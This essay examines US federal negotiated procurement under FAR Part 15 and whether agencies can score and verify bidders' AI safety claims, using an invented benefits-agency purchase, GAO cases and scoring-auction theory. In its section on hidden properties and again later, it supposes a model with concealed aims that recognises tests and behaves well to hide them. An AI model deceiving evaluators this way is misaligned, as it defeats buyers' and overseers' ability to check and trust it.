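# Scoring AI safety in government procurement: can a buyer verify what bidders claim?

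## How negotiated procurement works and what a safety claim is

The United States federal government buys more goods and services than any other buyer, and most of its agencies buy under one rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Part 15 of the FAR, "Contracting by Negotiation", governs the largest and most important of those purchases. The agency first publishes a description of what it needs and the criteria it will use to judge offers. Companies then submit written proposals. The agency compares them, may negotiate with the stronger bidders, takes revised proposals and awards the contract to the bidder whose proposal it considers the best value, which need not be the cheapest.

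Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, does not fit this procedure well. A company selling a frontier model will make safety claims, which are statements about how the model behaves, what harm it could enable and how the company manages those risks. A government buyer often has no good way to check these claims. Some people think agencies should rate bidders on safety just as they already rate them on technical quality. Sceptics reply that such ratings would reward whoever promises the most. Some sceptics would therefore keep safety out of the ratings and write it into the binding terms of the contract, while others would have independent auditors examine the developers and let the buyer rate the audit. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the procedure and on what sort of claim a bidder is making.

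### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI assistant to answer applicants' questions and draft letters for its caseworkers. The *Contracting Cone*, a guide from DAU, the Defense Department's school for acquisition staff, presents Part 15 as one option when other buying methods and existing contracts do not meet the need, or when the need calls for comparing proposals and negotiating. Suppose the agency decides that one of these conditions applies.

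The agency will probably talk to industry first. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, has rewritten Part 15, and nearly all agencies now work from the new text. *FAR Overhaul* encourages agencies to circulate drafts and requests for information before a competition opens. A developer might answer such a request with twenty pages on how safe its model is, but that response is not an offer, and the agency cannot form a contract by accepting it.

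The competition itself starts with the request for proposals (RFP). It describes the requirement and the expected contract terms, specifies what bidders must submit, and lists the evaluation factors, the criteria the agency will use to rate proposals. Every factor that will affect the award must appear there, along with its relative importance. Price must be a factor, with narrow exceptions, and so must quality in some form. Past performance (the bidder's record on earlier contracts) must also be one, unless the contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the government, explains in writing why it does not fit the purchase. Agencies otherwise have broad discretion, so the benefits agency may make safety a factor but does not have to. However, factors must "support meaningful differentiation between competing proposals", and a safety factor may not do that if every bidder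 submits much the same assurances.

An RFP can state the relative importance of its factors without using percentages. It might say that technical quality matters more than safety and safety more than past performance. It must also say whether all the non-price factors together are significantly more important than price, about equal to it, or significantly less important. Bidders read these statements closely because the statements indicate how much more the buyer might pay for a better safety rating.

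Bidders then submit proposals, each containing an offer, which consists of promises, and a good deal of information that promises nothing. In *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*, a November 2025 review, Edwards complains that much of the government's own workforce mistakes the whole proposal for a promise. Much of what evaluators rate, according to Edwards, is information that promises nothing. In the benefits agency's case, "we will deliver a monthly log of every request the assistant refused" is a promise, while "our model resisted 98% of attacks in our own tests" is information. If the 98% figure turns out to be wrong, the company may be in trouble for a false statement, but it has not broken a promise.

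An evaluation team rates each proposal against the published factors and no others. *Subpart 15.3*, the part of the older FAR text on choosing a contractor, allows any rating method, including colours, adjectives, numerical weights, rankings or a mixture. The agency need not tell bidders which method it uses. Adjectives are common, typically on a scale from "outstanding" through "good" and "acceptable" down to "unacceptable". The adjective summarises a written record of strengths, weaknesses and risks, so two proposals with the same adjective can have quite different records. "Scored" is the usual shorthand for being rated by any of these methods. Evaluators score a proposal on safety when they rate it on a safety factor, whether the result is 87 out of 100 or "good".

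*FAR Overhaul* defines two terms used in that written record. A deficiency is a failure to meet a material requirement of the RFP, and a weakness is a flaw that raises the risk of unsuccessful contract performance. The second definition matters for AI because some dangers may not count as weaknesses. If the RFP asks only for prompt, accurate letters, a model's ability to help somebody culture a pathogen does not obviously raise the risk of unsuccessful performance. An agency that wants its evaluators to consider such dangers should make avoiding them part of the contract's purpose or a separate evaluation factor.

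The agency can award the contract at this point, without negotiating, if it stated in the RFP that it intended to. Otherwise the contracting officer sets a competitive range, the group of proposals that stay in the running. Under the older text, the range included "all of the most highly rated proposals", subject to a cut for efficiency. GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, summarises the new definition as covering the proposals the contracting officer considers "best suited for further negotiation". This gives the officer more discretion, so a developer with a middling rating and an obviously fixable gap in its safety plan might now get in ahead of a higher-rated rival with nothing left to discuss. It is hard to say yet how officers will use this discretion.

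The contracting officer then negotiates with every responsible bidder in the range. ("Responsible" roughly means fit to hold a government contract.) The officer has to raise each bidder's deficiencies and significant weaknesses, and may raise other points. Unlike clarifications, negotiations allow bidders to change their proposals afterwards. A clarification lets a bidder fix a clerical slip or explain an ambiguous sentence, but it cannot cure a deficiency. For example, if the benefits agency asks a developer what "regular testing" means, the answer may be a clarification. If the agency says that yearly testing is too rare and the developer offers quarterly testing instead, the two are negotiating.

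When the talks end, each remaining bidder gets the same amount of time to submit a written final proposal revision. The government tells bidders that it intends to make its award without asking for another revision. The agency evaluates the final revisions, and the source selection authority then picks the winner. This authority is the contracting officer unless the head of the agency has appointed someone else.

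Losing bidders can ask for a debriefing, in which the agency explains how it assessed their proposals, and under the current rules they can ask follow-up questions. A bidder who still thinks the agency broke the rules can protest to the agency or to an outside body, often the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress that hears such challenges. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that, under a rule the FAR Council proposed in June 2026, a bidder who takes a protest within the agency above the contracting officer could receive a redacted copy of the evaluation and of the award decision. Anyone rating safety claims should therefore expect a losing bidder and its lawyers to read the reasons for the ratings.

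### Three ways of choosing a winner

The last step depends on a choice the agency made at the beginning. Suppose three proposals for the AI assistant remain, and all meet the minimum requirements. The first costs $10 million and is rated "acceptable", the second costs $12 million and is rated "good", and the third costs $15 million and is rated "outstanding".

Under the *tradeoff* approach, any of the three could win. The source selection authority decides whether the benefits of a more expensive proposal merit the extra cost. Here, it must decide whether "good" is worth $2 million more than "acceptable", and whether "outstanding" is worth another $3 million. This is the only approach in which the buyer weighs safety against money directly. Most proposals for scoring the safety of frontier AI assume a best-value tradeoff.

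Under *lowest price technically acceptable*, the $10 million proposal wins automatically. Every requirement is a gate that a proposal either passes or fails, and a bidder gets no credit for exceeding the minimum. *FAR Overhaul* lets agencies outside the Defense Department use this approach only when they can describe their minimum requirements comprehensively and clearly, see little or no value in anything above them, and expect to need little subjective judgment. Those agencies must also avoid it, as far as practicable, when they are mainly buying information technology services, cybersecurity services or other knowledge-based professional services. A civilian agency buying a frontier AI service would therefore have some trouble justifying it. An agency running a tradeoff can also use gates, by setting a few pass/fail safety requirements and rating everything else.

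At the other extreme, under *highest technically rated with a fair and reasonable price*, the agency decides in advance not to trade quality against cost. It picks the top-rated proposal, here the $15 million one, and checks only that the price is fair and reasonable. If it isn't, the agency repeats the check with the next-highest-rated proposal. The ratings matter a great deal in this approach, because a bidder that gets an undeserved "outstanding" for its safety prose does not have to beat anyone on price.

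Agencies may combine these approaches. They may also split a purchase into phases with separate awards and set criteria that a bidder must meet to move to the next phase.

### Where the rewrite of the rules stands

Two versions of Part 15 are currently in circulation, which can confuse anyone who looks up a rule. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14275, which directed officials to reduce the FAR to provisions that are required by statute or otherwise needed for sound procurement or for economic or national security. The FAR Council posted its model replacement for Part 15 that September. Because posting it did not change the regulation, each agency had to adopt the model text through a class deviation, a standing authorisation to depart from the FAR as codified. *FAR Class Deviation 2026-01 Amendment 2* (Johnson, 2026), which is in force at the Department of Health and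 Human Services, requires contracting staff there to follow the model text instead of the codified one. Wiley's lawyers write that "virtually all" federal agencies have adopted the deviations.

The formal rulemaking began on 23 June 2026, when the FAR Council published the first four of twelve planned rules. OMB, the White House budget office, presented them as the first of three releases. The proposed rule for Part 15 came in the second release, on 18 September 2026, as part of FAR Case 2026-003, according to Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The comment period ran for only a month, to 19 October, and the proposal gives no date for a final rule. Wiley expects the changes to Part 15 and to Part 12, which covers commercial products and services, to affect contractors more than anything else in that release.

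The wording may well change again. According to Wiley's tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the proposed rules go further than the deviation text agencies have been using. The last four proposals had not yet appeared when Wiley updated the tracker in late September. Some former regulatory text has also moved into the FAR Companion, a non-binding guide. Still, the parts of the procedure that matter most for safety factors are fairly secure. The duties to publish the factors and their relative importance, and to evaluate price and quality, come from statute, which the FAR Council cannot repeal.

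### Four kinds of safety claim

"Our model is safe" can mean several things, and a buyer who asks bidders to describe their "approach to AI safety" will probably get all of them in one paragraph. Separating them helps because evidence for one is often no use for another.

Some claims concern **behaviour in use**, meaning what the model does when real people, including hostile ones, use it in the buyer's own setting. An example is "the assistant will not disclose one applicant's records to another". The benefits agency can test this claim, but the result will depend on which requests it tries and which version of the model it has been given.

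Claims about **dangerous capability**, such as "the model cannot give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon", concern the most that the model could do for someone determined to misuse it. Caseworkers will not ask for such help, and the agency may have nobody on staff who could judge the answer. If the claim is false, the harm falls mainly on people outside the agency. A tester can refute the claim with one clear success, but even a hundred failures would not prove it, because the testers could have failed by not trying hard enough.

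Other claims are about **the developer's practices**, such as "we test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release, and a named executive can stop the release". Because these claims describe the company, running the model can't verify them. Someone has to read the company's records or talk to its staff. Even if they confirm the practice, it could lapse a year into the contract.

The hardest claims to check concern **hidden properties**, such as "the model has no aims that it conceals from its users or developers". If a model had such an aim and could recognise when it was being tested, it might behave exactly like a model without one for as long as concealment served the aim. Both models would then produce good test results. The claim is still meaningful and may be true, but the bidder may be no more able to check it than the buyer is, and so could make it sincerely and still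 be wrong.

Edwards's distinction between promises and information applies to all four. A developer can promise future behaviour, or promise to keep up a practice. A claim about capability or hidden aims is more naturally a statement of fact about the current model. The developer can still warrant that fact, which means promising that it is true and accepting the consequences if it is not. But the warranty's usefulness depends on the buyer's chance of discovering that the claim is false and convincing somebody else.

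### Observable and verifiable

Economists who study contracts distinguish between observable and verifiable properties. A property is *observable* if the buyer can detect it for itself, whether before or after the award. It is *verifiable* if the buyer can also prove it to an outsider who can enforce the contract, such as a court.

In the benefits agency example, the contract requires the assistant to "take appropriate care with vulnerable applicants". Some months after the award, the caseworkers who read its letters every day think it does not. It tells a recently bereaved man, correctly and in the second line, that his payments will stop. It gives confident answers to people who plainly needed to speak to a human. Everyone in the office agrees, so the lack of care is observable. The agency now wants its money back. The developer points out that each letter was accurate, produces a thousand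 others that read perfectly well, and brings an expert who thinks the tone was fine. A judge who has never worked in a benefits office has to decide what "appropriate care" required, and might reasonably conclude that the agency has not proved a breach. The agency then cannot enforce the requirement, even though its own staff can see that the assistant fails to meet it.

A clause could instead require the assistant to pass any message that mentions self-harm to a human within five minutes. Both a caseworker and a judge could check this in the system logs, so the property is observable and verifiable. Rewriting every vague safety term this way would often be an improvement, but the rewritten term tends to cover less than the buyer cared about. An assistant could pass on every message that contains a listed self-harm term and still be careless with everyone else.

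Evaluators rate bids before the award, so a property that the agency can observe only after months of use cannot affect those ratings, but it can affect the next competition. An agency that has watched a model behave carelessly does not need a court's agreement to decline to renew the contract or to record what it saw in the developer's performance record, which other agencies will normally have to consider when the company bids again. Past performance can count only for companies that have a record, though the record need not come from government work. Under *Subpart 15.3*, bidders may point to similar contracts with private customers, and the agency must consider those along with whatever it learns from other sources. If a bidder has no relevant record, or no information about it is available, evaluators must rate the bidder neither favourably nor unfavourably on past performance.

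## The case for scoring safety alongside price

The US Navy already rates bidders on safety, at least when it buys construction. GAO's *AIC International, Inc* (2010) concerns a competition to build government facilities on Guam. The Navy made safety one of five equally important technical factors, which together counted for significantly more than price. Bidders supplied three years of injury rates, citations from the federal workplace safety agency and any safety awards. AIC, one of thirteen bidders, had nine citations and unremarkable injury rates. The Navy rated its safety "marginal" and ranked it tenth. AIC protested, and GAO found the evaluation reasonable. People who want agencies to score the safety of frontier AI are asking for much the same thing, though AI safety is harder to assess.

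### Why a score and not just a minimum

Agencies would not need a new law to score safety, since they already choose their own evaluation factors and can leave room for judgment in applying them. PubKGroup, a trade publisher, reports a protest over an RFP that asked for key staff's résumés without an objective standard for judging them. GAO found this acceptable because the RFP clearly defined each position. The FAR Council's *FAR Companion* (2025) also encourages new approaches that comply with the FAR.

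Evaluators already deal with uncertainty. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection*, an article mainly about software that helps evaluators, lists risk, feasibility and the credibility of a bidder's management approach among the things they have to judge. They rate a company's plan to move forty million records by December, for example, even though nobody can verify in March that it will do so without losing any. If agencies could rate only what they could prove, they would have to drop a good deal of ordinary evaluation. I put limited weight on this comparison, though, because evaluators have seen many data migrations go wrong and know roughly what a bad plan looks like, while few of them have comparable experience with frontier models.

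The better argument concerns incentives. Suppose the benefits agency sets a gate: the assistant must handle at least 90% of hostile requests correctly. A developer whose model manages 91% has no reason, in this competition, to spend another $2 million getting to 97%. It would have to raise its price to recover the money, and evaluators would give it nothing in return. If the agency scores the result instead, the same $2 million might win the contract. (Economists call this kind of competition a scoring auction.)

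Scoring safety also means the agency doesn't need to know in advance what bidders can achieve. A pass/fail threshold of 97% might leave it with one bidder or none, while a threshold of 80% might exclude nobody.

Scoring safety in the competition for a $40 million contract is unlikely to change how a developer trains a model that it also sells to everybody else. It could more plausibly affect how the developer configures the model for this customer, what it tests and how much it discloses. Many agencies using similar factors would have more influence. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) makes a version of this argument, saying that suppliers adapt to procurement standards because government contracts are lucrative. The paper also treats universally applicable metrics for safety and reliability as a precondition, and the field does not have them yet.

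### Who proposes it

David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, has made this case since 2020. Rubenstein's *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) proposes reforms at every stage of a purchase, from planning to performance, and argues that procurement law can check the government's use of AI in ways that other bodies of law miss. A companion report (Great Democracy Initiative, 2020) covers evaluation in more detail. It notes that contracting officers may already include ethical AI among the factors they use to evaluate bids, and argues that the law should require them to, with a weight they set for each purchase. Vendors would then "compete for an ethical edge" because they would know that the agency would compare their answers.

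Rubenstein thought this would sacrifice "little or nothing". That seems too optimistic, since every extra factor takes evaluators' time and gives a losing bidder something else to protest. The proposal would also need some extending to cover frontier AI, where one concern is that a model might help somebody make a weapon. Rubenstein used "ethical AI" to mean transparency, accountability, privacy, security and fairness, and the examples were systems that predict reoffending or screen job applicants.

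The Great Democracy Initiative report suggests nine questions for bidders, including questions about testing, known biases and how the vendor will stop the system drifting from its purpose. All nine begin with "describe" or "explain", and a bidder could answer most of them by writing well. One also asks whether the vendor would permit independent audits, which invites a commitment.

In the same report, Rubenstein also offers an alternative to scoring, in which the contracting officer would treat a vendor that refuses third-party audits as not "responsible", and so ineligible for the contract. In 2020 Rubenstein considered a certification system premature, because standard metrics might entrench incumbents and stifle innovation. By 2022, in The Regulatory Review's *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI*, Rubenstein was more open to having a body such as NIST, the federal standards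 agency, write ethical standards that bidders would have to meet.

The Trump administration's main instruction on buying AI is OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025). It covers solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, except those for national security systems. OMB does not tell agencies to score safety. It suggests evaluation criteria in a footnote, but these are about competition and avoiding dependence on one vendor. They include well-defined software interfaces, open-source licences and transparent pricing.

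However, OMB does require agencies to test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" during evaluation. It also advises them to look for AI risks they had not spotted before the proposals came in. An agency that does both will collect much of the evidence a safety factor needs. It might as well publish the factor, because otherwise its evaluators cannot give credit for what the tests reveal.

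Of the federal instructions discussed here, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) comes closest to an order to score safety. The May 2026 letter lists what contracting officers should put in solicitations for AI, including evaluation criteria on "responsible AI and risk mitigation capability". The department defines responsible AI broadly to include robustness, fairness and benefit to society. It leaves the weight, subfactors and rating scale to the contracting officer, and for now it exempts its management and operating contracts.

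Outside government, the engineering body IEEE has a procurement standard, IEEE 3119. IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* describes the standard's six processes, which separate evaluation of the vendor from evaluation of the product. This is sensible, because a good company can offer an unsuitable system. IEEE also sells training that includes rubrics for scoring vendors. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) observes that usability requirements are a poor fit for systems whose behaviour is probabilistic, and proposes "procurable and verifiable" requirements for how people and AI systems work together.

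### A model safety factor

The following purchase is invented, including the bidders, thresholds and figures. The benefits agency now wants to use its AI assistant nationwide for five years. In its RFP, safety and technical quality are equally important, and past performance is less important than either. Together, the three are significantly more important than price. Safety has four subfactors in descending order of importance, and the first, the agency's own tests, counts for more than the other three combined.

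| Subfactor | What the bidder supplies | Outstanding | Good | Acceptable | What evaluators rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the agency's tests | Access to the exact version offered, for 2,000 difficult conversations no bidder has seen | Fewer than 2 serious failures per 1,000 | 2 to under 5 per 1,000 | 5 to 10 per 1,000 | A result |
| Misuse testing | Full reports of tests for help with biological and cyber attacks | Reports cover the version offered, others could repeat the method, and an outside tester agrees | As for outstanding, but only the bidder's staff ran the tests | Reports cover an earlier version and explain what has changed | Evidence |
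| Incident record | A two-year log of safety incidents and two customers the agency may call | Customers confirm the log and heard of every serious incident within a day | Customers confirm the log and heard within a week | Customers confirm the log, but some notices came later | Evidence |
| Safety plan | Ten pages on monitoring, updates and responding to trouble, including signs that the model behaves differently under test | Specific, properly staffed and suited to the agency's work | Thorough, with minor gaps | Adequate, but partly generic | The quality of a description |

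A serious failure means disclosing another person's records or giving false advice that would cost an applicant money. For misuse testing, every passing rating also requires the reports to show that the model's safeguards hold. Otherwise, a bidder with a dangerous model could earn "outstanding" by documenting it thoroughly.

Only the agency's own tests measure what the model did. The ratings for misuse testing and the incident record depend on how well somebody else's evidence supports the bidder's claim, and the same would be true of outside audits. The plan is rated on how good it looks on paper, and a consultant who will never work on the contract may have written it. Claims about hidden aims go in the plan largely because the agency has no test for them. Answers to most of Rubenstein's nine questions would go there too, unless the agency also asked for documents.

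The Navy had an easier job because every builder calculates its injury rate the same way. Each divides the number of incidents that keep employees off the job by the hours all employees worked, then multiplies by 200,000. AI has no equivalent measure that every developer must calculate the same way. GSA and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have announced a joint effort to develop more consistent tests for agencies to use before they adopt a system, which may eventually help.

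An agency can probably score safety without an industry benchmark, judging by GAO's *Hi-Way Paving, Inc* (2015). For an airfield repair in Florida, the Navy sorted bidders' injury rates into bands, from "very low risk" below 1.0 to "extremely high risk" above 4.0. Hi-Way's rate rose over three years from the very low band to the high one. The company argued that its latest rate was meaningless without a published industry average. GAO rejected the argument because the Navy had told bidders in the RFP that lower rates would count for more and that evaluators would look at trends.

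The Guam decision shows a risk in drafting such a factor, because an AI developer's lawyers might well conclude from it that their client should volunteer as little as possible. Another bidder in that case, Overland, had a very high injury rate in 2007, and two of its employees died in a work-related traffic accident that year. Evaluators counted these as two significant weaknesses but found four strengths to offset them, and rated Overland "satisfactory" for safety, a grade above AIC. Pacific West omitted its history of citations and also got "satisfactory", with three strengths to offset the omission. AIC complained that the Navy had punished it for being candid, but GAO upheld all three ratings.

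The invented factor therefore includes two gates. More than 10 serious failures per 1,000, or a missing incident log, eliminates a proposal whatever its other merits. Buyers commonly combine gates with ratings. In one two-phase competition that GAO reviewed, bidders had to pass a go/no-go test on whether they could get a bond, and evaluators rated their technical approach. Safety was one of seven elements in the technical rating and was not rated separately. An AI buyer should rate it separately, because a good overall rating could otherwise hide a weak safety record.

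### Is the safer offer worth $6 million?

Two offers remain after final proposal revisions.

| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $40 million | $34 million |
| Behaviour in the agency's tests | Outstanding (3 failures in 2,000) | Acceptable (16 failures in 2,000) |
| Misuse testing | Outstanding | Acceptable |
| Incident record | Good | Good |
| Safety plan | Good | Outstanding |
| **Safety overall** | **Outstanding** | **Acceptable** |
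| Technical quality | Good | Good |
| Past performance | Good | Good |

In the Florida competition the Navy paid $51.9 million when Hi-Way had offered $49.85 million, a premium of about 4%. The winner also led on experience, technical solution and past performance, so the decision does not show how much extra the Navy would have paid for safety alone. Here the premium is almost 18%, and safety is the only justification for it.

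The official cannot simply point to the adjectives. GAO treats them as guides to a decision, and in Hi-Way's case it excused one that did not match the evaluators' own narrative, because correcting it would not have changed the winner. Courts let the official adopt the evaluation team's analysis, according to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, but the decision must show independent judgment. The invented official might write something like this:

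> Offers A and B are equal on technical quality and past performance, so I must decide whether A's advantage in safety is worth its $6 million premium. In our tests, A's assistant failed seriously 3 times in 2,000 conversations and B's failed 16 times. Eleven of B's failures disclosed an applicant's details to somebody else. With samples of this size, A's true rate could be as high as 4.4 per 1,000 and B's as low as 4.6, so I am confident that A is safer but less sure by how much. We expect about 30,000 conversations a year of the difficult kinds we tested. At the measured rates, A would fail in 45 of them and B in 240, a difference of 975 failures over five years. The premium therefore comes to about $6,150 for each failure avoided. Our privacy office spends about $5,000 investigating a disclosure and notifying the people affected. That figure leaves out the harm to the applicant, who in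 some of our cases is hiding from a violent relative. I consider the premium worth paying. A's misuse testing is also better supported, but I would not pay $6 million for that alone, because our caseworkers' use of the assistant involves little risk of misuse. B wrote the better safety plan and I have given it credit, but the RFP makes the plan the least important subfactor, and nothing in B's plan would have prevented the failures we saw.

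The older FAR text did not require officials to quantify a tradeoff, and many would leave the arithmetic out. Including it lets a sceptical reader see the weak point, which is the estimate of 30,000 difficult conversations. If the true number is 3,000, each avoided failure costs about $61,500, and the official would need a much better account of the harm.

The order of the subfactors matters as much as the arithmetic. If the RFP had made the safety plan more important than the other three subfactors together, B would have had the better safety rating as well as the lower price, and would have won easily without any change to either model.

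### Turning a description into a result

The agency could improve its design by making bidders carry out part of the safety plan before the award. Suppose eight bidders submit written proposals, and the agency keeps three for a week of live demonstrations. During that week, without warning, it tells each bidder that its assistant has just disclosed an applicant's record. Staff then time how long the bidder takes to acknowledge the report, contain the problem and deliver a fix that passes the tests. B promised in its plan to contain problems within an hour. In the demonstration it takes nine hours, and its first fix breaks the assistant's letters in Spanish. A takes seventy minutes. Evaluators can now rate what each bidder did as well as what it promised, and the "outstanding" they gave B's plan looks too high.

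The RFP would have to state that incident response during the demonstration counts towards the safety rating, though it need not disclose when the fault will occur. The agency would also have to set its rating bands beforehand. A nine-hour response might be "acceptable" for a letter-drafting tool but disastrous for a system that issues payments.

Phases also reduce the time spent on testing. If a caseworker needs three minutes to grade each conversation, 2,000 conversations take 100 hours per bidder, so testing all eight bidders would take 800 hours and testing three would take 300. But the agency would then eliminate five bidders based largely on their written submissions, perhaps including one with a safe model and a poorly written proposal. It could reduce that risk by running a short test on every bidder in the first phase and leaving the safety plan until the second.

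OMB already encourages much of this. It asks agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use, including on the agency's own networks, and to consider building a test environment on government systems. But it places these demonstrations in market research, before the competition opens, so they cannot affect bidders' ratings. An agency that wants to rate bidders on them should repeat them once it has proposals. For evaluations during the contract, OMB requires agencies to use test data that the vendor cannot access. The same precaution makes sense before the award, because a bidder that had seen the 2,000 conversations could tune its model to them.

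An interview is a cheaper option. The Department of Commerce (2026), in a provision on vendors that use AI to write their quotes, reserves the right to question bidders by phone about the experience they described in writing in the first phase, and to consider the answers in its evaluation. These answers are still the bidder's own claims, but an engineer who will run the incident desk should be able to explain what happens if the assistant starts leaking records at two in the morning, and a hired proposal writer probably can't.

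The most ambitious version uses separate awards for each phase. The agency could pay A and B to run three-month pilots with real applicants, while caseworkers check every letter, and then choose between them for the national contract. The agency would learn some things before committing itself that it normally learns only afterwards, such as whether the assistant is clumsy with bereaved people. But three months of good behaviour would be weak evidence that the assistant has no concealed aims.

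## The case that competition rewards unenforceable promises

The theory behind scoring safety, which the economist Yeon-Koo Che set out in *Design Competition through Multi-Dimensional Auctions* (1993), depends on the winner delivering what it offered. Sceptics about safety scores mostly accept Che's reasoning, but they object that a buyer of frontier AI often cannot hold the winner to its offer. They argue that a scored competition then gives bidders an incentive to promise a great deal and deliver very little.

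### Che's scoring auction

In Che's model the buyer announces how it will score offers, each bidder submits a price and a quality level, and the highest score wins. The model needs five symbols:

- *q* is quality, which here means the level of safety.
- *p* is the price.
- *s(q)* is the credit, in dollars, that the buyer gives for quality *q*. An offer's score is *s(q) − p*.
- *θ* (theta) measures how expensive it is for a particular bidder to provide quality. A bidder with a low *θ* is efficient. Each bidder knows its own *θ*, and the buyer and the other bidders do not.
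- *c(q, θ)* is what it costs that bidder to deliver quality *q*.

The winner earns *p − c(q, θ)* and the losers earn nothing. A bidder that thinks it needs a score of *t* to win must set its price at *s(q) − t*, which gives it a profit of *s(q) − t − c(q, θ)* if it wins. Because *t* does not depend on *q*, the bidder does best by choosing the *q* that maximises *s(q) − c(q, θ)*. It therefore adds safety as long as the next improvement earns more credit than it costs, and its rivals affect only the price it bids.

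Suppose a buyer values a basic AI assistant at $40 million and each step on a safety scale from 0 to 5 at another $8 million, so that *s(q) = 40 + 8q*. Costs are *c(q, θ) = 20 + θq²*, also in millions. An efficient developer with *θ* = 1 offers level 4 at a cost of $36 million, because level 5 would cost another $9 million and earn only $8 million of credit. A less efficient developer with *θ* = 2 stops at level 2, at a cost of $28 million. If both charged their costs, their scores (value minus price) would be 36 and 28. The efficient developer wins, and if it can guess its rival's position, it charges just under $44 million for an assistant worth $72 million to the buyer.

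Che's result needs enforceable quality because it assumes the winner bears *c(q, θ)*, the cost of delivering the same *q* that its bid was scored on. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) includes this in its auction rules, under which the winner "must deliver a contract" worth its winning score. One of its examples is highway construction. By 2003, 38 American states had begun scoring bids for large, urgent projects on time to completion as well as cost, which works because both the state and a judge can count the days.

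A Part 15 competition is looser than this, since agencies describe the importance of their factors in words and an official makes the final tradeoff. The difference may not matter much. Huang and Xia (2019) point out in *Procurement auctions under quality manipulation corruption* that if bidders know what the buyer wants, a competition in which the buyer picks the bid it likes best works like a scoring auction that uses the buyer's true preferences.

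### Taking enforcement away

If the winner can instead deliver whatever level of safety it likes, claiming level 5 costs no more than claiming level 2, so both developers claim level 5. *Public Procurement with Unverifiable Quality* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2016) notes in a footnote that every firm would bid the maximum quality if firms could bid on quality that no court can enforce and the scale had a maximum. Since the claims are equal, the developer with the lower price wins. After the award, each added level of safety costs the winner money and brings in none, so it delivers level 0.

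| | Enforceable safety | Unenforceable safety |
|---|---|---|
| Level the winner claims | 4 | 5 |
| Level the winner delivers | 4 | 0 |
| Price | $44 million | $20 million |
| Winning score | 28 | 60 |
| Real value to the buyer, minus price | $28 million | $20 million |

The winning score has more than doubled, so an agency that judged its competition by the scores would think it had gone unusually well, even though the agency is now worse off. It doesn't overpay for what it gets, because the two bidders still undercut each other when both exaggerate, but it doesn't get the safety it wanted. Its $8 million loss doesn't include any harm to people outside the agency.

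The buyer does worse still if only one bidder exaggerates. Suppose the efficient developer honestly offers level 4 and would bid as low as its cost of $36 million, which would give it a score of 36. Its rival claims level 5, which earns 80 points of credit, so it can beat that score at any price below $44 million. The rival then delivers the basic assistant, which costs it $20 million. The buyer pays about $44 million for something worth $40 million, and the honest developer loses the contract.

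These results are extreme because the model leaves a lot out. Real developers have commercial customers to keep and staff who would object to delivering nothing, and evaluators can give less credit to claims without evidence. In the invented benefits competition, the agency's own tests avoid the problem, but the safety plan is much more vulnerable to it. A weaker version of the argument seems right for anything like that plan: the more credit evaluators give to a claim nobody will enforce, the more they favour bidders who are comfortable making it.

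### When an auction is the wrong procedure

How well scoring compares with other ways of buying depends heavily on whether the contract can enforce quality. Scoring does well when it can. Asker and Cantillon (2008) prove that a buyer gets more from a scoring auction than from setting minimum standards and taking the cheapest offer that meets them, which is the formal case for scores over gates. Asker and Cantillon (2010), in *Procurement when price and quality matter*, then compare scoring with bargaining. In their model, each supplier privately knows its fixed cost and its cost of adding quality, each of which is either high or low. On average, the best scoring auction captures more than two-thirds of what the buyer would gain by replacing a simple efficient auction with the theoretically best procedure. Bargaining often does worse than the simple auction, except when a supplier's two costs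 are closely related or the buyer already has a good idea of fixed costs.

In Asker and Cantillon's model, "bargaining" means that the buyer talks to one supplier at a time and can't go back to a supplier once talks have failed. Negotiations under Part 15 are different because the agency keeps several bidders in the competition, and when Asker and Cantillon let their buyer return to one earlier supplier, bargaining improved greatly. They also state that quality in their model is "contractible", so their results can't settle what to do about a safety claim that no contract can enforce.

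Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, make the opposite assumption, that sellers know the quality of what they are selling and the buyer does not. Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, restates the model in a simple form. Several similar sellers each have an item whose quality is already fixed. A better item costs its seller more to part with, and the buyer learns the quality only long after paying. The lowest bid then tends to come from the seller with the worst item. Manelli and Vincent wrote in their 1992 working paper of the same name that auctions in these conditions typically get the buyer the lowest-quality object.

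A buyer might avoid this by making fixed offers instead of holding an auction. Suppose three developers have systems that cost them $20 million, $30 million and $40 million to supply, and each system is worth three times its cost to the buyer. In an auction that pays the winner the second-lowest bid, the buyer pays $30 million for the $20 million system, which is worth $60 million to it, and gains $30 million. If the buyer instead picks a developer at random and makes a fixed offer of $40 million, any of the three will accept. The buyer then gets a system worth $90 million on average, a gain of $50 million. Manelli and Vincent show that the best procedure is often to put suppliers in order and make each a fixed offer in turn. When better systems are worth only a little more than they cost, this advantage disappears and an auction is the better choice.

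The buyer in the example has stopped selecting the worst system but has not found the best. In Zhang's version of the model, no set of bidding rules can make the better seller more likely to win, because a seller with a poor, cheap item can always copy the bid of a seller with a good one and gains more from doing so. Zhang's own solution is an auction that bans bids in the price ranges where low bids are most suspicious. Sellers who wanted to bid in a banned range move up to the next permitted price, and ties there are broken at random, which a federal agency would have some trouble justifying to a losing bidder.

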